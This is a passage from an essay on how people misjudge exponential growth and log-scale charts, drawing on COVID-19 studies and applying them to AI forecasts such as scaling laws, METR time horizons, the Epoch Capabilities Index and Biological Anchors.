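Forecasters often want to know what happens if growth slows. Schonger and Sele also had students estimate the effect of measures such as hand-washing and social distancing that would cut the growth rate from 26 to 9 percent a day, or lengthen the doubling time from three days to eight. The measures would prevent about 985,000 cases within 30 days. The median estimate was 8,600 among students who saw growth rates and 82,000 among those who saw doubling times. Students also estimated how many days the country would gain before reaching one million cases. The median was 60 among those who saw growth rates and 50, the correct answer, among those who saw doubling times.

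Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, reanalysed the answers of the 227 students who had estimated numbers of cases. They checked whether each student's estimate of the cases prevented by slowing the outbreak equalled the difference between that student's estimates for the fast and slow outbreaks. Most students underestimated the cases prevented by even more than their other answers implied. Among students who considered the slowdown first, each extra 100 cases in the difference between the two outbreaks was associated with only 37 more cases prevented if they saw growth rates, and 14 more if they saw doubling times. Students who had already estimated both outbreaks were more consistent, at 69 more with growth rates and 81 more with doubling times.

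The same mistake could affect how people judge a slowdown in AI. If growth in training computation fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, computation would multiply by about 190 over the next 5.7 years instead of 10,000. Readers would probably underestimate that difference. They might judge the slowdown more accurately if it were described as a delay, which is 4.3 years for a gap of 4 OOMs.

Knowing about the bias didn't protect the students from it. Among those who estimated cases, 83 percent of those given growth rates and 91 percent of those given doubling times thought most other participants had guessed too low. People also seem to overrate their own answers. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, participants strongly overestimated their accuracy on such problems. Levy and Tasoff found that people's wrong answers cost them $13.94 on average, but they would pay only $5.76 for the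 right answer.

Schonger and Sele recommend the rule of 72, which approximates the doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. At 9 percent a day, it gives eight days. But the rule works only for fairly small percentages. Fivefold yearly growth is an increase of 400 percent, for which the rule gives just over two months instead of the correct 5.2 months.

### Reading values from a log axis

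People often see trends plotted as lines on charts. During the first months of the pandemic, newspapers published charts of cases and deaths on both linear and logarithmic scales, and several research teams tested how well the public understood them.

In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of the country's total COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. Half saw a linear axis and half a log axis. The researchers asked whether deaths had risen more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. About 84 percent answered correctly with the linear axis and 41 percent with the log axis. For a similar question about an invented disease, where prior knowledge couldn't help, the figures were 92 and 10 percent.

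On a log axis, a curve can flatten even while the quantity grows by more each week than it did the week before. Most people evidently read the curve's height as if the axis were linear.

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, found the same mistake among 95 students in Lithuania, about half of whom studied computer science and half foreign languages. The students saw graphs of invented case counts for three countries. One point lay halfway between 100 and 1,000 on the log axis, so its value was about 300. Only 42 percent of students who saw that axis chose 300 from four possible answers, and many chose 500. With a linear axis, 86 percent answered correctly. Similarly, a training run plotted halfway between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP on a log axis used about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but someone who read the axis as linear would say 5.5 × 10²⁶.

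The students also had more trouble comparing increases on the log axis. 95 percent correctly identified when cases in Spain had grown more using the linear axis, but only 42 percent did using the log axis. When they compared how the difference between Spain and the Czech Republic had changed, 93 percent were correct with the linear axis and 54 percent with the log axis. The computer science students were no better than the language students, though they were more confident.

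### Extending a trend

Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on a log axis, and people are good at extending straight lines. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots, and found that people extended the linear trends precisely and with little bias. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues report that people in that experiment underestimated exponential trends less when the graphs had log axes. Results also varied with the amount of scatter in the data and with whether people pointed to a position or named a number.

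*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) tested 122 volunteers recruited through social media. After a short explanation of log scales, they saw 20 graphs of the first 20 days of an imaginary outbreak and predicted the number of cases on day 30. The correct answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 cases. Growth averaged 31 to 38 percent a day and slowed over time.

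The volunteers predicted the slowest outbreak almost correctly when they saw it on a log axis. They did worst with a linear axis that ran up to 10,000, as it might on a chart that includes a country with a more advanced outbreak. A young outbreak looks almost flat on such an axis. Changing the range of a log axis made no difference. Log axes still did not remove the bias at faster growth rates, and for the three fastest outbreaks they had no clear advantage over linear axes that fitted the data closely.

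Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found both sides of this trade-off in the same students. The students who had misread values on the log axis were better at predicting whether Czech cases would grow like Spain's or like Finland's, with 96 percent correct against 60 percent for the linear axis. When predicting a number, students guessed too low with the linear axis and too high with the log axis. They had to extend the line and then read its height, so they could extend it correctly and still misread the value.

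Romano and colleagues seem to contradict these results, because their participants made better predictions with the linear axis. They predicted total US deaths one week ahead, on 25 April. About 41 percent of those who saw the linear axis gave a figure in the range that the researchers considered accurate, compared with 30 percent of those who saw the log axis, whose predictions tended to be too high.

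The likely reason is that US deaths were no longer growing exponentially. The total rose from 39,014 to 54,256 that week, or about 2,200 a day. The statistical model that Romano and colleagues used to define an accurate prediction also projected roughly the same number of deaths every day, which makes the total a straight line on a linear chart. Hutzler and colleagues had tested nearly exponential growth. People seem to predict best when the axis makes the trend straight, so a log axis helps only if the quantity is growing exponentially.

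A little teaching can improve both skills. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave their students two explanatory slides and graphs with more labels, then repeated the questions. The share who read the halfway point correctly on the log axis rose from 35 to 89 percent among computer science students, but only from 50 to 58 percent among language students. With the linear axis, correct answers about which country Czech cases would follow rose from 61 to 93 percent. No comparison group answered twice without the slides, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from the extra labels.

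### Whether the axis changes attitudes

Misreading a chart does not always change which policies a person supports. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020. One group saw a linear chart of the country's cases, another saw a log chart, and a third saw no chart. All three groups supported the stay-at-home instruction about equally and gave essentially the same estimates of when people would return to work.

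Sevi and colleagues suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds or seen plenty of charts. A linear chart also had little room to increase support, since 54 percent of respondents gave the instruction the maximum score of 10.

Romano and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the axis does affect attitudes. People who saw the linear chart worried more about the health crisis and wanted non-essential businesses to stay closed for about 15 days longer than those who saw the log chart. But they were less supportive of closing the businesses in the first place and expected to wear masks less often. The researchers guess that the log chart made the crisis look close to its end, so people who saw it favoured strict measures for a short time.

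This evidence is weaker than it sounds. In a simple comparison of the two groups, none of the five attitudes differed significantly at the usual 5 percent level, although worry came close. All five differences became significant only after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, including how well people had understood the chart and predicted deaths. The axis had strongly affected both of these, so adjusting for them can create a difference between groups that random assignment had made comparable.

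The simple comparisons therefore agree with the Canadian result, though Romano and colleagues cite another experiment by Ryan and Evers in which log axes did affect policy preferences. It is reasonable to expect the choice of axis to change how readers describe AI progress and where they think a trend is going, but much less clear that it would change their views on regulation.

### Applying the results to AI forecasts

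Most of these participants were students or members of the public, and AI forecasters know more about growth. Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009), in *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth*, ran four experiments with both laypeople and experts. Both groups clearly underestimated growth at rates above 1 percent, though experts underestimated it by less. Econlib (2009) quotes figures from the paper for one question, where the correct answer was the total growth from 25 years at 5 percent a year, which is 238.64 percent, or only about half an OOM. Around nine in ten participants guessed too low.

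Experts also have trouble with log axes. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite a study in which professional ecologists interpreted graphs more accurately when the axes were linear. Findings about ecologists and economic experts may not apply to AI forecasters, who may use log charts every day and can calculate a date instead of guessing it. The bias is probably a bigger problem for people who read the forecasts.

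These experiments also covered short periods. Schonger and Sele's fast outbreak grew by three OOMs, similar to many AI gaps, but did so in a month. Hutzler and colleagues asked for predictions ten days ahead. Romano and colleagues asked for predictions one week ahead, and deaths rose by only 0.14 OOMs in that week. People may think differently about growth over five or ten years, because they can imagine many things that might interrupt it.

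They would often be right to do so. A student who answered 15,000 cases was wrong because the question fixed the growth at 26 percent a day for 30 days, whereas the growth of AI training computation is not guaranteed to stay at fivefold a year. Someone who expects less than 10,000-fold growth over the next 5.7 years may have failed to compound the rate, or may expect the rate to fall. To tell which, a researcher would have to ask what growth rate the person expects in each year and check whether their total follows from those rates.

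## How AI charts make the same progress look large or small

The COVID-19 charts in those experiments had either a logarithmic vertical axis or no logarithmic axis. AI companies also publish charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis, which has the opposite effect on how progress looks. The choice of axis matters for charts of what developers put into AI, such as computation or money, and for charts of what the resulting systems can do.

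### Log-y and log-x charts

Toby Ord compares log-x and log-y charts in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. A log-y chart has a logarithmic vertical axis. Ord's example is a chart of Moore's law with a vertical axis running from 1,000 transistors to 50 billion, on which fifty years of exponential growth appear as a straight line. He thinks this makes spectacular progress look merely respectable.

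A log-x chart has a logarithmic horizontal axis, which usually shows computation or cost. OpenAI used one in September 2024 to introduce o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose in a nearly straight line as it used more computation. But each equal step to the right multiplied the computation, so steady gains in accuracy required exponentially more of it.

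Suppose a model scores 20 percent on a test at a cost of $1 per question, 40 percent at $10, 60 percent at $100 and 80 percent at $1,000. On a log-x chart, these points form a straight line. On a linear axis one metre long, the first three points fall within the first ten centimetres, and the line rises slowly across the other 90. Someone who reads log axes as linear, as many people did in the COVID-19 experiments, would think that each gain of 20 percentage points costs the same extra amount.

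A straight line on a log-x chart is also weak evidence of a clever method. Ord points to *Large Language Monkeys*, which ran language models up to thousands of times on the same problem and kept the best answer. This brute-force approach still produced roughly straight lines on log-x charts between about 20 and 80 percent. Ord would be more impressed by a steeper line or a higher ceiling. He illustrates a steeper line with a chart of machine-learning research tasks on which people improve faster with extra time than AI models do.

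Horizontal distances on a log-x chart are easier to interpret than vertical ones. If two models' lines are half an OOM apart horizontally at the same score, one model reaches that score for about a third of the other's cost. Ord interprets the change from o1-preview to o1 roughly this way.

### A million times the compute

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord examines the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers described in 2020. These laws relate a language model's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, to its number of parameters and the computation and data used to train it. Loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation.

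OpenAI's chart did not make this obvious, because both axes were logarithmic and stretched so that the line ran from corner to corner. The horizontal axis covered many OOMs, while the vertical axis covered only about half of one. By the same formula, one OOM of computation lowers the loss by 11 percent.

By Ord's figures, training computation rose about 5,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which would lower the loss by about 35 percent. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. A reader would expect very different things from another 5,000-fold increase (3.7 orders of magnitude) depending on which description they had seen.

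Ord writes that AI progress is impressive as a function of time even if it is not as a function of resources, and he does not conclude that scaling has failed. Companies had room to spend thousands of times more, and the possible rewards were large enough to justify it.

One reply to Ord is that loss is a poor measure of what people want from AI. Some loss will always remain, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. A small fall in loss may also be enough to make a model useful. It would make no sense to spend $100,000 on a single answer to get a slightly better essay, but it could be well worth it to solve a research problem that a $100 answer always gets wrong.

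The computation needed for a given result also falls quickly. Ord uses estimates from Epoch AI in which training computation grows fourfold a year and better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year. Effective compute therefore grows twelvefold a year, so a million-fold increase takes 5.6 years instead of the ten it would take from raw computation alone. Ord answers that the algorithms only reduce the computation for each step by a constant factor, and that the next halving will still take another million-fold increase. That is a good reason to worry about how long progress can last, but it doesn't slow the current rate.

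In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ben West, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, objected that the value of AI models might also grow exponentially, which would make exponential costs affordable. OpenAI had published graphs in which its computing power and revenue both roughly tripled every year. Ord suspected that the revenue was paying for the computation rather than resulting from it, and doubted that ten times the computation in one year would have brought in ten times the money. He expected scaling to become perhaps half as important to AI progress as it had been since 2020, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onward.

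### How the o3 cost estimate fared

Ord's main example of a misleading log-x chart shows results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people but were very hard for language models. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 88 percent, a few months after o1 scored 32 percent. Many people concluded that AI had improved enormously in three months.

But the two models' points were also far apart horizontally. At its most expensive setting, o3 used more than 1,000 times as much computation as the cheapest version of o1. Each puzzle cost about $3,000, while an untrained person would solve it for $3. Ord multiplied the threefold yearly gain from algorithms by a 1.4-fold yearly fall in the price of computation, which gives about fourfold, or 0.6 OOMs, a year. At that rate, closing a gap of three OOMs takes five years, so he thought the chart showed what would be affordable in 2030. His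 best guess was that AI would take years, but fewer than six, to beat 88 percent at a human-level cost.

Costs fell much faster than that. In December 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a verified score of 90.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per task. It put the cost of the earlier o3 result at about $4,500 per task, which means a drop of about 390-fold in a year, or 2.6 OOMs instead of the expected 0.6. The remaining gap to the human cost was only fourfold. Even at Ord's original rate, closing it would take one more year, for a total of two years instead of five.

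There was an early sign of this at lower scores in 2025, when, according to the technology site The Decoder, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 21 percent at about five cents a task, while the older o1-pro needed about $11 for a comparable result. This 220-fold difference exaggerates the progress, because o1-pro was an expensive way to get that score. Ord's figures imply that the cheapest version of o1, which scored about 25 percent, cost less than $3 a task. The improvement would then be at most 60-fold, which is still about three years of progress at fourfold a year.

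The starting cost was also uncertain. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* put o3's cheaper setting at about $200 a task, based on o1-pro's prices, and the expensive setting used about 172 times as many resources. That implies a cost of $34,400 a task, four OOMs above the human cost, and Ord's method would then give a wait of 6.7 years. But this uncertainty matters less than the rate, since the cost fell by more OOMs in one year than it would in four at Ord's rate.

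Ord was right that o1 and o3 were not comparable at the same cost, and he warned that the historical rate for training might not apply to the cost of running models. His estimate failed because he applied a general rate of improvement to a single benchmark. Developers had strong reasons to improve on that benchmark, and OpenAI had tuned the o3 model on the chart specifically for it. Costs for other abilities may fall more slowly. When the foundation released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, Data Phoenix reported an estimated score of only 4 percent for the cheap setting of o3, though at least two people with no special training solved each task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

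### What one OOM of effective compute buys

The benefit of an OOM of computation depends on how someone measures ability. Redwood Research's analysis behind the scenario of 20 million AI workers tries to estimate this benefit for AI that already matches top human experts. Developers can use better algorithms to run more copies of a model, run it faster or make it smarter. Redwood guesses that one OOM of effective compute could simultaneously provide three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a twentyfold improvement in rank among human professionals, such as going from the 2,000th best software engineer to the 100th best.

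Redwood tentatively prefers standard deviations (SDs) to rank as a measure. It estimates that each OOM brings a gain of about 1.2 SDs, with the same increase in copies and speed. The table shows Redwood's approximate ranks for a profession of two million people and how much each further SD improves the rank.

| SDs above the median | Rank | Improvement in rank from the last SD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | – |
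| 1 | 300,000 | 3-fold |
| 2 | 50,000 | 6-fold |
| 3 | 2,700 | 19-fold |
| 4 | 63 | 43-fold |

An AI that gained one standard deviation (SD) a year would improve in a straight line on a chart of SDs, but it would seem to speed up every year on a chart of ranks, even a logarithmic one.

The evidence for 1.2 SDs per OOM is thin, as Redwood says. GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3.5, and it scored 0.5 SDs higher on the SAT, 1.2 higher on the law school admission test and 1.9 higher on an advanced calculus exam. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about one SD better at competitive programming than the model before, probably with about ten times the effective compute. The Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4 SDs per OOM, and a comparison of brain size with IQ suggests 2 to 6. Six more OOMs might therefore add anything from a few SDs to 36, so a forecast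 of what AI can do after six OOMs depends far more on this conversion than on the computation itself.

### How METR computes a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR introduced a method of measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, which avoids having to convert from computation. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This differs from how long the model itself works, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

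METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it has to use estimates instead. It then runs the AI model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts success from task length:

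**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

In the original paper, models' horizons for 80 percent success were about a fifth as long as their horizons for 50 percent success. A model with a two-hour horizon for 50 percent success would then complete 80 percent of 24-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of ten-hour tasks. These percentages are averages across tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

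A few more points of raw score can double the time horizon because the tasks cover a wide range of lengths. The original tasks took people from about one second to 30 hours, a range of five OOMs, or 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over that range on a log scale, each doubling of the horizon would cover about one-seventeenth of them, or 6 percent. The real tasks are not spread perfectly evenly, but Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, also found about six points of raw score per doubling in METR's data.

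For example, GPT-5 completed about 70 percent of the tasks and had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 75 percent and had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 would look only slightly better on a chart of raw scores, but a chart of time horizons would show it doing tasks about twice as long.

### Disputes over the human times

The method depends on knowing how long tasks take people, and critics say that METR does not know this well enough. Most of the longer tasks came from the HCAST collection. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin calculates that METR had about three successful human attempts for each HCAST task it used, mostly from people in its own professional network. METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. When METR tested tasks from its own software, the engineers who maintained that software were 5 to 18 times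 as fast as the people it had hired. Witkin also points out that no model in the original paper completed more than 30 percent of the "messiest" half of the tasks, which most resembled real work.

Defenders reply that if every human completion time is overestimated by the same factor, the horizons are wrong but the doubling time is right. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, this error moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Witkin answers that the errors are probably larger for long tasks, where expertise saves more time. Suppose one-minute tasks really take a minute, but tasks listed at five hours take an expert only one hour. The range between them shrinks from 8.2 doublings to 5.9, so a doubling time of seven months becomes nearly ten.

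*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested some of these concerns by reanalysing METR's data. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less reliable. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could also change, but the analysis could not test this. Witkin's objection to the slope could therefore still be correct, though his conclusion that the chart provides almost no information is too strong.

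### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), much as an IQ test combines different kinds of question. The ECI rises in a nearly straight line, while time horizons curve sharply upward over the same period. Someone who saw only the ECI might therefore expect steady improvement rather than the explosion that the time horizons suggest.

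As Lewis explains, the two measures use almost the same mathematics. The ECI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

**score = σ(α × (C − D))**

σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If α is 1, a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty scores 27 percent, a model at the same level scores 50 percent, and a model two units above it scores 88 percent. Epoch fits C, D and α together, using about 200 models and 50 benchmarks.

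METR's formula becomes the same equation if C is the logarithm of the time horizon and D is the logarithm of the task's length. So a steady rise in C appears as a straight line on a chart of the ECI and as exponential growth on a chart of the time horizon in hours. METR's curve also becomes nearly straight on a logarithmic vertical axis. The two charts look different mostly because of their axes, and that difference alone shouldn't change anyone's forecast.

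The ECI's scale is arbitrary. Epoch once gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the scale and gave it 150. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 50 percent more capable than a model that scores 100.

### Whether AI capability has an interval scale

Lewis argues that no existing chart can show how fast AI capability is growing, because nobody has an interval scale for it. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps stand for equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. AI benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not whether the gap between them is larger than the gap between two other models.

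Lewis says the ECI's apparently equal steps come from an assumption. Epoch's formula treats a rise from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark as one unit because it uses a particular S-curve, but other curves fit the data about as well. The results also depend on which benchmarks people build. If new benchmarks separate models more sharply than old ones, steady progress can look like acceleration.

This might explain why both charts appeared to speed up in 2024. Benchmark developers were then releasing many tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, just as companies began training models to reason. METR's suite combines very short tasks with the longer HCAST tasks, and its trend steepens at about the point where models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. The two charts may therefore share an error, in which case their agreement would not confirm a real acceleration. Lewis calls this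 evidence far from conclusive.

Time horizons are measured in hours, which form an interval scale, but Lewis objects that hours of human work are not equal steps in ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, this upgrade would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a log scale, the upgrade is 1.3 doublings, which sounds more reasonable for a new version of the same model.

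Lewis suggests that AI time horizons may grow exponentially because of how long tasks take people, rather than because AI ability grows exponentially. The time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child who hasn't memorised the times tables might take far longer than an adult to do a multiplication, and the adult might need weeks for a problem that a mathematics student solves in an hour. Few people would call the student hundreds of times as capable as the adult. If human time works this way, steady gains in AI ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons.

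A METR researcher replied to an earlier version of this argument online. The researcher said that METR built its tasks to cover a wide range of lengths and found that models' success fell along an S-shaped curve as the tasks got longer. That result wasn't guaranteed, since on some other benchmarks the length of a task hardly predicts whether models can do it. The researcher also thought that an exponential relationship matched everyday experience, because people can usually break a complicated task into several simpler ones. For example, getting groceries means driving to the shop, shopping and driving back.

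But the researcher agreed that a model with twice the time horizon needn't feel twice as good. Someone using it on long projects would step in half as often, but each correction would take longer, because the model would have written more code and failed in more complicated ways. The researcher guessed that doubling the horizon might make such work only about 1.2 times as fast.

Their positions are therefore closer than they first appear. The researcher defends the time horizon as a measure of task length, and Lewis mainly objects to treating it as a measure of general capability. Lewis's argument refutes claims such as "AI became twice as capable this year". It is a weaker objection to forecasts of when AI will reach a particular time horizon, because those require a reliable trend in hours but not a theory of how much capability each additional hour represents.

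### The state of the trend in November 2026

METR's latest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), show time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, which is almost exactly one OOM a year. The original paper had found a doubling every seven months, or one OOM in a little under two years. The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, compared with about one hour in March 2025. METR had to add longer tasks to measure this, because its old set was unreliable for horizons above 16 hours.

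An estimate from the old task set led Ajeya Cotra to doubt a good forecast. In January 2026, she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40. Opus 4.6 then came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she concluded that her forecast was much too low. But the 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original median, although METR used different tasks to measure it.

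Models were weaker when success required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

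Anthropic's models show a similar acceleration on the company's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025 they have improved 1.9 times as fast as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR estimated more broadly that progress had roughly doubled in speed, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

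High scores on either chart don't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from the ECI with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their own staff's work. At 80 percent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Some of this difference may come from converting ECI scores into hours, since METR didn't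 measure those horizons directly. Some real tasks may also be impossible for anyone, which would make an 80 percent success rate very hard to reach.

### From a distance on a chart to a date

To get a date from a time horizon chart, someone must choose a target task length and assume the trend will continue. In notes that METR published nine months after its original paper, one of that paper's main authors uses a target of one working month, or 167 hours. Extending the old trend from 2025 gave a date of 2030 for reaching that target. From a time horizon of 27 hours, the gap is 0.8 orders of magnitude, or 2.6 doublings. Models would reach the target around September 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in mid-2028 at the old rate of seven months.

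This date applies to tasks like METR's and a 50 percent chance of success. Changing either adds to the gap. The table shows how much longer the wait would be in each case if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months.

| What changes | Factor | Doublings | Added wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons are overestimated by the typical difference between people | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4 months |
| The target is OpenAI's internal work, using Naam's ratio at 80 percent success | 33 | 5.0 | 18 months |
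| The task is using a computer by looking at its screen | 40–100 | 5.3–6.6 | 19–24 months |
| The model must succeed 99 percent of the time | 70 | 6.1 | 22 months |

The range for using a computer by sight comes from the METR author's notes. The factor of 70 comes from Ord's simple model, which assumes an AI is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. This factor is very uncertain, and Ord mentions another analysis that differs from METR's by a factor of 20 on the length of tasks AI can complete with high reliability.

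On a chart with a logarithmic y-axis, an error of a factor of 33 in the horizon delays the predicted date by only a year and a half, so people who trust the trend often worry little about such errors. But the delay stays fixed only if AI improves at the same rate on both kinds of task. Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the charts would predict. If that continues, the gap will widen, and adding a fixed number of months will not correct the date.

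The date also depends on whether the trend continues in the same form. The METR author notes that the forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines, includes a setting for how much easier each doubling is than the last. Changing this setting can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. It is hard to tell from existing data which value is right.

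It is harder to predict when AGI will arrive from the ECI. A forecaster can extend its trend line to any score, and if progress doubles in speed, the wait for that score halves. But nobody knows what score AGI would have, and because the scale has no natural size, no score is an obvious target. Charts of test loss have the same problem.

On a log-x chart, a forecaster who knows how fast the cost of a given score is falling can convert the horizontal distance between two models at that score into a date, as in Ord's o3 example. The vertical distance can't be converted this way, because a model that scores 56 points higher may be years ahead, or its developer may have spent a thousand times as much on each question.

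## Dividing the gap by the rate in the Biological Anchors forecast

Forecasters turned distances in OOMs into dates long before anyone charted time horizons. They usually compared a computer with a brain, counted the OOMs between them, and divided by the OOMs that computers gained each year. The best-known forecast of this kind, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, gave a median date of about 2050. Most forecasters now think that was too late, and later writers have largely explained why.

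### Moravec's comparison of computers with brains

*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes thirty years of Hans Moravec's own estimates. When he worked on robot vision in the early 1970s, AI researchers' computers performed about 10⁶ operations a second. He guessed that the brain performed about 10¹², a gap of six OOMs. The cost of transistors was falling a hundredfold every decade, or 0.2 OOMs a year, which would close the gap in 30 years. Moravec thought that spending on the scale of the Apollo programme might close it in about ten years, by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. His colleagues found even this pessimistic, since many believed that existing computers were already fast enough.

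*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) explains how Moravec made a new estimate based on the retina in the mid-1980s. The retina detects about a million edges and motions ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second. Scaling up by the number of neurons gave him 10¹³ for the whole brain. Robotics computers still ran at 10⁶, so the gap was now seven OOMs, or 35 years at the old rate. Moravec predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach the target by 2020 or 2030.

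In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, which raised the target to 10¹⁴, and he wanted that power in a $1,000 computer. Requiring ten times the power at a tenth of the price widened the gap by two OOMs, which would have added ten years at the old rate. But the cost of computing had begun to fall faster, and he still expected computers to reach the target by about 2030.

Supercomputers passed Moravec's 1980s target early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second, but no human-level AI followed. Moravec points out that robotics researchers couldn't use such machines. His figure also left out the computation needed to train a mind, counting only what was needed to run one.

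### Cotra's six anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. In the report, TAI is AI that could raise the world's economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work.

Most of her probability went to the idea that it would be a neural network somewhat larger than the brain. For this case she used the formula

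**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the computation the model performs for each second of its experience. Cotra used about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs, with K and α taken from existing models. H is the effective horizon length, the number of seconds of experience in each example. H is only about a second for a model that learns by predicting the next word, but it might be months or years for one that learns to carry out long projects, because that much experience might be needed before its performance can be judged.

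Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. H multiplies the other terms, so raising it from one second to one year adds 7.5 orders of magnitude to the result.

She considered three other comparisons. The lifetime anchor starts with the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs by the age of 32. She added three OOMs, a correction she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", to account for AI models learning less efficiently than children. The genome anchor assumes a brain-sized model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. She assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time during those 10¹⁶ seconds, each performing about as much computation as a nematode worm.

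| Anchor | Central estimate, in FLOP | OOMs above GPT-3's 10²³ | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
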